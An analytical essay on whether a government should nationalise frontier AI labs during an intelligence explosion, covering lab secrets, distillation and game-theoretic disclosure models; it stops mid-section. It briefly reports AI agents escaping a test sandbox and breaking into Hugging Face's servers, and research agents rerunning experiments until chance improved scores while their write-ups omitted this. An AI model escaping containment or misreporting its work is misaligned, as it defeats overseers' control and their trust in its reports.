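# Nationalising AI research during an intelligence explosion, and making companies share their secrets

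## What nationalising AI research would mean, and why secrets matter

Nationalising AI research means giving a government control over who does that research, on what terms and with what access, up to and including ownership of the companies. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are, a former OpenAI employee proposed the idea in a 2024 essay, and it has since appeared in a formal recommendation to Congress and a senator's bill. Much of the case for it rests on the prospect of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do most AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. A government that took control at such a time could combine the secrets that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors keep from one another. Whether that would help or hinder the research depends a good deal on what kind of secrets these are and how the companies respond.

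### How an intelligence explosion would work

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, because designing machines is intellectual work. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument assumes this step repeats, with one system building a second, which builds a third.

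AI progress depends on compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models) and software (the methods, data and code that turn compute into a capable model). New chips take years to design, manufacture and install, but a software improvement can feed into further research almost immediately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on an explosion driven by software alone.

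Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI could do an expert researcher's job at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The AI researchers would look for better methods, and each improvement would let the same chips run more of them, or more capable ones, to look for the next.

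Good ideas also get harder to find, so the loop need not speed up. Economists describe this balance with r, the returns to research effort, which is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total effort put into improving it doubles. If r is 1, the growing workforce offsets the growing difficulty and progress continues at a steady rate. Progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. At those values, if AI research were fully automated and nothing else slowed it, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

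"Nothing else in the way" is a large assumption, because experiments also use compute, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run for a leading model can last three months or more regardless of how many researchers there are. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and have no direct evidence on how much slow processes would matter. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found the field divided on whether an explosion will happen, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure how far automation has gone.

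A weaker form of the loop is already running. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, while people still chose which problems to work on. Chan and colleagues cite later Anthropic figures, in which the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. They judge that the productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

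### Why control and secrets would both gain value

If AI progress ran at ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the current rate. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. They also note that companies use their newest systems internally first, which means much of an intelligence explosion could happen where no official can see it. Both points give a government reason to want a presence inside the companies before anything dramatic happens.

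An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that yields a better model from the same compute. Normally, a company that lacks one can partly make up for it by buying more chips. In a software-driven explosion, nobody could add many chips in the few months that might matter, so secrets would become more valuable. Adopting a method early would also speed up the search for all the later ones. Pooling secrets then looks attractive, because companies that work in secret use scarce compute to discover the same things.

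Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, estimates that putting American compute under one organisation would bring the scaling of models forward by about a year. This estimate covers only hardware. Sharing methods might increase the gain, though the difficulty of getting them from unwilling owners would reduce it.

A fast explosion would also put the government at a disadvantage, because a method worth having in March could be obsolete by June. If an order took a year to draft and defend in court, the research the government received would be mostly out of date.

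### Degrees of control

A government can direct a company without seizing it. The phrase "soft nationalisation", which entered the AI debate in 2024, describes a government that adds controls one by one as its security worries grow and takes full ownership only as a last resort. These controls include resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants, approval of large training runs, seats on the board, security clearances for researchers and, closer to full nationalisation, state ownership of the resulting intellectual property. The reasons for expecting this gradual approach are mostly practical. Some of the leading labs are part of corporations worth more than a trillion dollars, whose shareholders would fight a takeover, and officials can get most of what they want through lesser controls.

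Events since then fit this account better than a sudden seizure. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes a similar sequence for the United States, from visibility to conditional permission to integration with defence and intelligence work. Seizure becomes a serious option only if those steps fail or a crisis intervenes. Writers use the terms differently, though. Adam Thierer (2026) of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses "soft" for government equity stakes and profit-sharing deals, which others would count as partial ownership.

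| Degree of control | What the government gains | Who has to see the research |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Facts about capabilities, incidents and the pace of internal research | Officials or auditors, who may need only measurements |
| Conditions on training or release | Power to delay or forbid a training run or a launch | Officials, in enough detail to judge the risk |
| Directed contracts | Work to the state's order, sometimes with first call on supplies | Officials; other contractors only if the terms require it |
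| Pooled project | A common stock of research, compute or both | Rival companies, if the stock includes research |
| Ownership | Votes, profits or full command | Nobody new, unless the owner orders it |

The last column separates two demands that people tend to confuse when they talk about "nationalisation". Under disclosure to government, a company reveals its research to officials, who may not pass it on. Under disclosure to rivals, the research reaches competitors, either directly or through the government. An executive order of June 2026 falls well short of even disclosure to government. As The Cairo Review describes it, companies may volunteer to give officials access to a model for 30 days before release, under confidentiality protections. Officials can test a model in that time without learning how the company made it. Chan and colleagues want compulsory reporting of measures such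 as the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the rate of efficiency gains. Those numbers would show how fast a company was moving, but a competitor who saw them would still not know its methods.

The government could own AI companies without making them share research. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50 per cent, payable in stock, that would give the public voting shares and equal representation on each company's board. His proposal did not require the companies to share research, so the government could own half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic while they continued to race each other. Fortune (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law. The government could also pool the companies' research without owning them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense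 Production Act, a 1950 law under which the president can make companies accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies, might let the government monopolise the necessary compute. Frontier training would then have to happen inside the government's project, whoever owned the companies.

The distinction between the two kinds of disclosure will work only if companies trust it, because a company that expects officials to pass its findings along will guard them from officials as carefully as from competitors. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority without firmly separating those roles. The same worry applies to secrets, because officials with a stake in one company could be reading another's reports.

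### Where the idea came from

In June 2024, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of mental work. Aschenbrenner expected the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than literal nationalisation.

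Much of Aschenbrenner's case for nationalisation was about security. He thought that China could steal the companies' algorithmic breakthroughs and their model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with the hardware run a model, and that no private company could stop a determined intelligence service. He also thought nationalisation would bring the companies' scientists and chips together and make it possible to "spend some of our lead" on safety, which competing companies would struggle to agree on.

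Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on the security implications of trade with China, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its first recommendation. All twelve members voted for the report. The specific measures dealt with money and supplies. They were multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority label for orders. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts and that the commission had left the method to the executive branch. The commission also left open whether the contractors would have to share anything with each other.

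In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) treat a US national project as one of four possible futures and list as an open research question how it could bring in other developers. They oppose such a project because they think it carries a high risk of war and of losing control of the AI. According to the commentary *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, by May 2026 no merger had taken place and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a project of this kind, although the dates Aschenbrenner predicted had not yet passed.

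The argument became public in 2026. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the company's refusal to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government later temporarily restricted access to one of Anthropic's models. In August, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) proposed turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandoned them. Scientific cooperation would replace competing training runs, and pay would fall to civil-service levels. Schneier and Sanders accept that some staff would leave. But their plan is for a market collapse, and they regard AGI as a fanciful goal. In an intelligence explosion, the companies would presumably be worth more than ever, and their researchers would have other job offers. By November, *No Bailouts, Just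 Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) was calling for seizure without compensation.

Thierer rejects every version of nationalisation, arguing that markets discover which technical ideas work by letting many firms try and fail, and that under government control officials would instead pick winners and companies would court officials. Thierer's main evidence is the regulation of American airlines and communications, where protected firms stagnated and consumers lost choices. Those regimes lasted for decades and covered industries selling established services, so they are better evidence against permanent control than against an emergency research project that might run for two years.

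### What "harming progress" can mean

Thierer's objection mainly concerns capability research, the work that makes models able to do more. A takeover could slow this research by driving away staff or removing the reward for discoveries. But Ord notes that an intelligence explosion could speed up capabilities relative to safety research, the work of keeping AI systems under control and checking whether they are. It could also move faster than companies can deliberate or society can respond. People who share these concerns might welcome slower capability research and object only if safety research slowed too, for instance because the same people do both.

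Slower American research would not necessarily shrink America's lead over China, because the lead also depends on how fast China moves. If a government project slowed American companies by a tenth but stopped China from copying their methods, the lead might still grow. A pooled project could also speed up American research and yet shrink the lead, if it gathered every company's secrets in one place and they were all stolen at once. Favaro and Clark think that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but that a slowdown which merely let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. So even if compulsion slows research, whether it is a mistake depends partly on which research slows and whether anyone else is catching up in the meantime.

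Judging compulsory sharing requires evidence on three questions. The first is whether the secrets can be transferred, since some are files and others are skills that nobody has written down. The second is whether their holders will give them up willingly. The easier a method is to copy, the more its owner stands to lose by handing it over, and a company that expects its lead to widen during an explosion has more to protect than it would in a normal year. The third is what would be lost by forcing holders who refuse, including the researchers who quit and the months spent on enforcement while Chinese laboratories keep working.

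## What AI companies keep secret and what they share today

AI companies publish little about their secrets, but outsiders can learn something from models with public weights, from how quickly rivals catch up, and from the companies' own reports on how their researchers work.

### Five kinds of secret

An order to hand over files would cover everything in this table except tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people have not written down.

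| Kind of secret | What a recipient needs in order to use it | How it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Enough suitable chips, and software to run the model | Copies like any large file, but soon goes out of date |
| Code and data pipelines | Similar hardware and models, or engineers to adapt the code | Copies easily, but may not fit |
| Written methods | Researchers who can fill in the details, and compute for trial runs | A few pages or a conversation may be enough |
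| Records of failed experiments | Enough detail to judge whether the failure would recur | Copies easily, if anyone kept the records |
| Tacit knowledge | The people who have it, or long contact with them | Moves when people move |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how much a recipient gets from weights alone. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) reports that Mozilla counted 16 notable open-weight releases, none of which included a full data recipe. Businesses use the models anyway, and the main obstacle to doing so is hardware. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more AI chips, which a rival frontier company could easily get.

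Weights lose value quickly, though. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, Hallard (2026) draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab and expects a model handed to the government to fall behind the best commercial models within a quarter. A government that wanted current models would have to keep taking new ones from companies or learn to make its own.

Code and data pipelines (the software that collects, filters and generates training data) are harder to put to use. Hallard points out that a rival knows immediately how to use more chips, whereas an improvement built around one company's model architecture may not work in another's. Even within a company, researchers can struggle with the code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes teams that held office hours to help colleagues get their experiments running. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents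 (AI systems that write, run and repair software) took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped its sessions. A company that received a rival's code could presumably use its own agents in the same way.

Datasets may also be easier to rebuild than they used to be. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, argued in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that competitors can now use AI to recreate a proprietary dataset without repeating the work that went into it. The exception is data that customers entrust to a particular company, such as their financial records.

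Methods can spread quickly once they are written up. Independent researchers developed Muon, a training algorithm, in the open on small models, and the developers of large Chinese models, including Kimi K2, soon adopted it. But a written description leaves the reader a lot to work out. In one of the tests in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 the text of a paper on SDPO, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 could not match the paper's results. Skilled people might have managed it, so the test shows only that the paper was not enough for a leading AI agent.

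A log of failed experiments could save a rival a good deal of compute, because published work mostly covers what succeeded and companies probably repeat one another's failures. But the log could mislead a rival, because an experiment can fail when someone carries it out badly. Owen and Bye also tested Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included SDPO. The model tried the method, got several bad results and gave up. A rival with only that log would have ruled out a method that works.

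### Whether the most valuable knowledge can be seized

Hallard argues that much of a lab's most valuable intellectual property is tacit, so it "can't be seized and transferred". Labs have no fixed procedure for building a better model. Staff choose settings for expensive training runs partly by instinct, and experiments sometimes succeed for reasons nobody can explain. In Hallard's view, the knowledge of a few researchers separates a leading lab from a middling one, and a researcher at the 99th percentile may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th.

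The pay gap is good evidence that companies believe this, but it is harder to tell whether they are right. Hallard's main example is Meta, which hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each and had still not regained a place among the top American labs by early 2026. Meta has since improved, and in November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* placed it above the best Chinese developers, though below Anthropic. A group of senior OpenAI employees left together to start Anthropic, which now has the highest-rated public model. The two cases also differ in money, time and luck, but they suggest that much of the useful knowledge belongs to teams that already work well together. A government that moved people one by one to a national project might therefore lose some of that knowledge.

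Studies of other technologies also suggest that written descriptions may not be enough to reproduce them. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser, and found that none had succeeded from written descriptions alone. The successful builders had all had personal contact with someone who already had a working laser, and had picked up some knowledge that neither side realised was important.

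Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a stronger claim about nuclear weapons in 1995, after interviewing American designers. They argued that design depended so much on judgement passed from older to younger colleagues that, after a generation without practice, the weapons might have to be partly reinvented. The Soviet Union's first bomb partly fits their account. The spy Klaus Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test their own until 1949. However, they spent much of that time producing plutonium, a physical bottleneck more like a shortage of chips than a shortage of know-how.

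AI differs from both cases because a model's outputs can help train its competitors, whereas people learn little about building a laser from owning one. AI developers can also test a copied idea on a small model within days. Followers come within months of the leaders without employing the leaders' teams, which would be very hard if the essential knowledge were all tacit. Hallard's claim would be more defensible if it said that people matter most for producing the next advance, while files and finished models are often enough to reproduce the last one. A government could therefore do much of the work of bringing lagging companies up to date with documents and weights alone, but it would need the researchers' cooperation to take over leading research.

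### How coercion could backfire

Hallard assumes that a determined enough government will find some legal route to what it wants, and asks what harm the attempt would do. Hallard argues through an invented scenario that extends the Pentagon's real dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. In it, the government obtains Anthropic's latest model, finds that it refuses certain military and surveillance work, and eventually compels the company to produce a version without those refusals.

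The staff comply, but they work fewer late nights, put more in writing to protect themselves and take twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people leave within a month. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as people intend, probably go first, because the order offends them most and many can afford to quit. Teams reorganise, and research slows in areas well outside the government's project.

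Investors notice next. Frontier labs have signed compute contracts worth billions or tens of billions of dollars, assuming they can keep raising money, and a lower valuation puts those contracts in doubt. The government guarantees the debts in return for board seats. It also brings classified work, which requires security clearances that stop some staff from talking to each other, and by the time the government controls the company, the company has fallen behind.

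Some of the steps are easy to believe. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers can join a rival at will, and according to Hallard a surprising number already have tens of millions of dollars. But no frontier company has gone through the whole sequence. The outcome also depends heavily on the government putting pressure on one company while its rivals carry on as before and hire its staff. If every American frontier company were under the same terms, an unhappy researcher could still retire, move abroad or do the minimum, but could not escape those terms by joining an American rival.

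Lost customers and failed funding rounds would take quarters or years to do damage, and an intelligence explosion might be over by then. But work could slow and the first employees could resign within weeks. If Hallard is right about who leaves first, compulsion would harm safety research first, which many supporters of government control most want to protect.

Hallard credits Herbie Bradley with the main objection to this argument, which is that every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research, and success would reduce the staff's bargaining power. A lab that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers is fragile, but if 15 executives oversaw largely automated research, it would look more like a defence contractor, which governments have decades of practice in managing. Governments can replace executives, threaten them with personal liability or take seats on company boards. Hallard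 thinks the most likely long-run outcome may be that the government waits until the labs no longer need the researchers who could quit.

This objection matters a great deal here because AI would do most of the research in an intelligence explosion. The argument from staff departures would be weakest then, which is also when the case for nationalisation would be strongest. The argument applies most in the run-up, when the companies still depend on people and an early intervention could drive them away.

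### How far AI has replaced the researchers

In late 2026 the companies still seem to be in that run-up. In the main part of their experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training method. They compared the results with the gain from SDPO, a method neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of that gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method made no real improvement. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scored highest, largely because it had memorised parts of SDPO, but still fell short of the original paper's result.

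This is one hard task, and agents do better when someone else has defined the problem. A second *Research acceleration* report, published by OpenAI in November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI acknowledged that part of the overall rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

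The same report includes a rough measure of how much labour the agents replace. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

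New ideas have so far come mostly from people. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One researcher said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would stay ahead in generating ideas for long. These are recollections by OpenAI's own staff, but they suggest that research is starting to depend less on a few people's judgement.

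Automation would also put more of a company's know-how into files that a government could demand or a spy could steal. An experienced researcher may abandon an approach after a moment's thought and leave no record, but an agent doing the same work usually leaves a transcript of its reasoning, code and failed attempts. These transcripts might be worth more than the agents' reports. When Owen and Bye checked the work of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, they found that both models had rerun near-identical experiments until chance produced a better score. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted the reruns and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing, but the transcripts showed them clearly.

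Weights would also become more valuable, because whoever has the weights of a model that can do research has a copy of part of the company's workforce. They may also have some of the company's methods, if it trained the model on internal documents. GPT-6 Astra's partial recall of SDPO shows that a model's weights can contain a method even if no description comes with them.

### How secrets already escape

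Staff who move between companies take what they know with them. Confidentiality agreements may stop them from taking documents, but they still remember which approaches worked. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and in February 2025 joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (2025) reported that Lilian Weng, who led safety work at OpenAI, had gone to the same start-up.

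A competitor can also learn from a company's model without hiring anyone, by training its own model on the other model's outputs, which is called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on distillation.

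Developers who distil a model most want its reasoning, the working it writes out before giving an answer. With millions of examples, they can train a smaller model to imitate how the stronger one tackles problems, without learning the algorithmic secrets the original company used to produce that ability. They still need a decent model of their own and the compute to train it.

In October Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 90 to 99 per cent less reasoning because of new safeguards (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, 2026). These include limits on moving reasoning data between accounts and a classifier that blocks suspicious requests. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* (2026) adds that the company gave up significant revenue by turning the traffic away. The percentage presumably covers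 only extraction that Anthropic can detect.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often model weights are stolen, or how well most developers protect them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made in 2023 and 2024. The average score for securing weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores count only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and several of the 11 do not train frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all scored above zero.

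The time followers take to catch up reflects the combined effect of leaks, published research and independent discovery. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

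Other measures give longer gaps. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In September, Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware suggested in November that the overall gap could grow to nine months as the United States tightened access to chips and the companies blocked distillation.

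All these comparisons measure from a model's public release, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the lead in research is probably longer than the lead in products. Even so, a lagging company given all of a leader's secrets today would, in ordinary times, save perhaps half a year. If Anthropic's safeguards hold, catch-up times over the next year should show more clearly how much of followers' progress came from distillation and how much they can work out for themselves.

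### What the companies share by choice

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Meta and Amazon later joined. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) describes a voluntary agreement in which members share information about threats, vulnerabilities and "capability advances". The last phrase could be read to mean that rivals tell each other how to build better models.

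The categories now in force are narrower. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists flaws in models, threats to them, and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A member might therefore tell the others that its new model can find software flaws at an alarming rate, without explaining the training that produced this ability. The Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols, under arrangements that protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

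Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were also using the Forum to share signs of distillation. They are in effect cooperating to keep their secrets, and each can gain without giving up a method, because an account network that one company has caught may be probing the others. Sharing with officials is looser still. A Frontier Model Forum (2026) brief from May describes voluntary and sometimes informal briefings on new capabilities or test findings, and calls for clearer legal protections to encourage them.

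The talks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held in September 2026 were about safety standards. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded body that would test the most powerful models before release. The proposed body was based on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies needed no antitrust waiver for such work (NDTV Profit, 2026), though the head of the Federal Trade Commission was wary of granting one. The White House pledge that six companies signed later that month also dealt with safety.

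As the participants describe them, none of these arrangements includes capability research. Companies could be exchanging it privately, but a company with a lead has a commercial reason not to, and the Forum's rules seem designed to keep such material out. The companies' record of cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they would voluntarily pool their methods if a government asked.

However, safety research is sometimes hard to separate from capability research. One way to catch a misbehaving model is to read its written reasoning, but whether that reasoning stays readable depends partly on how the company trains the model. An industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable would probably require companies to compare some of their training choices. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on this problem when OpenAI dismissed him in autumn 2026.

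### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work from its offices for six days to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. This disclosure was limited and friendly, since OpenAI had invited the investigators and the subject was safety.

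At the start of October OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the METR investigation. The company said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement carried in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* (Financial Express, 2026), its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

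The researchers give a different account. Korbak said the only reason OpenAI gave him, and only verbally, was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said the company had told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the three said in a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

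OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included anything a competitor could use, and they cannot rule out a serious breach. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (2026), notes that a company may have good reasons for keeping such details private, but expects the dismissals to make employees at OpenAI and elsewhere more cautious about speaking.

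That caution would be a problem for any government relying on disclosure. Officials sent to inspect a company would need its staff to explain what the files mean, and employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with invited investigators may say as little as possible. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A law that compelled disclosure would need to set out just as clearly how employees may work with government inspectors, and to protect those who answered the inspectors' questions.

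## Economic models of when a leader shares its findings

The leading AI companies do not share their methods with each other today, but nobody has offered them much to do so. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1980s, mostly thinking of patents, drugs and aircraft. In their models, a lead usually gives a company less reason to share for free. If others can pay for what the leader knows, a lead raises the price, and the companies can reach a deal only if they gain enough by working together.

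### A race in two stages

Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, study two firms racing to complete the same two-stage project. For a fighter jet, the stages might be a new engine and then the finished aircraft. For an AI company, they could be a new training method and then a much better model built with it. A firm can begin the second stage only when it has a solution to the first, either its own or one its rival has revealed.

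The first firm to reveal a solution to stage one earns a prize, p1, such as patent income or scientific credit. If both firms already have the solution by then, they split p1. The first to finish stage two earns the final prize, p2. Revealing the first solution lets the rival start on stage two at once, with an even chance of winning p2. Keeping it secret lets the firm work on stage two alone, but the rival may solve stage one in the meantime and claim half of p1.

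The firms do not know at the start whether stage one can be solved. If it can, each firm solves it at a rate H, and a firm with the solution finishes stage two at a rate μ. (A rate of 0.5 a month means an average wait of two months.) Work on stage one costs money, so a firm that keeps failing becomes pessimistic and eventually quits. Its rival cannot see that it has quit.

Song and Zhao prove that this game has only one equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither firm would gain by changing) in which both firms follow the same rule. Each firm reveals a solution it finds early, keeps a later one secret, and quits if it has found nothing after long enough. Early in the race, the rival will keep trying for a long time and may well succeed, so the firm takes p1 while it can. Later, the rival is close to giving up, and revealing the solution would keep it in the race.

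The comparison is easiest to see just before the point of quitting. Suppose p1 is 1, p2 is 4, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival has also succeeded in secret. A firm that reveals its solution expects 2.85: 0.7 from the cases where it gets all of p1, 0.15 from the cases where it gets half, and 2 from an even chance at p2. If the firm withholds its solution, there is a 70 per cent chance that the rival quits and leaves it both prizes, worth 5. In the other 30 per cent of cases, the two firms are level and each expects 2.5. Withholding is therefore worth 4.25. The difference of 1.4 comes entirely from the cases where the rival quits and the firm wins p2 outright instead of having an even chance at it.

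Frontier AI companies show little sign of giving up, so this part of the model may fit them less well than it fits a drug company with a failing project. But a rival too far behind to catch up has in effect left the race, so a leader that expected an intelligence explosion to put its rivals in that position would have the same reason to keep its findings to itself.

### Why a larger prize favours secrecy

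In this model, a firm discloses early only if p1·H is greater than p2·μ. Suppose a firm has solved stage one early and is considering keeping the solution secret for one more day. During that day the rival might solve stage one too, which happens at rate H and would make the firm lose half of p1. The firm might also finish stage two while it still has a head start, which happens at rate μ and would gain it the half of p2 that it would otherwise expect to lose. Disclosing immediately is better if the expected loss from waiting, p1·H/2, is larger than the expected gain, p2·μ/2.

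If p1 is 1 and p2 is 4, H has to be more than four times μ. For example, if a rival would need three months on average to discover a training method, turning the method into a finished model would have to take more than a year.

Song and Zhao do not discuss AI, but an intelligence explosion would probably break this condition. The final prize would be larger, because the company that finished first might stay ahead for good. The second stage could also be shorter if AI agents did most of the engineering. If it took six months instead of a year, while the rival still needed three months to find the method, a firm would reveal its solution only if the final prize were worth less than twice the first. AI companies probably don't meet that condition even now, since publishing an algorithmic secret earns them little beyond credit and some help with hiring.

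Automation would also help the rival find the method, which would raise H. If both stages became ten times faster, the ratio of μ to H would stay the same and only the prizes would matter. So far, Epoch AI's tests and OpenAI's own figures suggest that AI is speeding up engineering more than invention. If that continues, μ will rise faster than H for a while, which favours secrecy.

Even when the condition holds, a bigger final prize (p2) makes firms hide their solutions for longer. Song and Zhao show that they hide them for a period of ln[H(p1 + p2) / (p1·H − p2·μ)] / (H + μ). In their numerical example, H is 1, μ is 0.5, p1 is 1 and p2 is 0.2, and the period is about 0.19 times the average time one firm needs to solve stage one. If p2 rises to 1, the formula gives 0.92 times that average. If p2 rises to 2, the condition fails and the firms never have a reason to reveal anything.

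The model probably overstates how much a leader in AI loses by revealing a method, because it puts the rival on equal terms immediately, as if using the method took no tacit knowledge. If the rival would need two months to get the method working, the leader could publish it and still have a head start.

Song and Zhao also find that when research is expensive, society would sometimes do better to give the whole project to one firm. In their example, the two competitors together put 0.588 units of time into stage one before quitting, while a single firm would put in 0.693. The competitors give up sooner because each worries that the other has already succeeded in secret. Song and Zhao suggest that a defence ministry might therefore assign a vital project to one firm. This is a fairly weak argument for a single national AI project, because it depends on companies quitting too early. When research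 is cheap, two firms persist slightly longer than one.

### Why some competitors share for free

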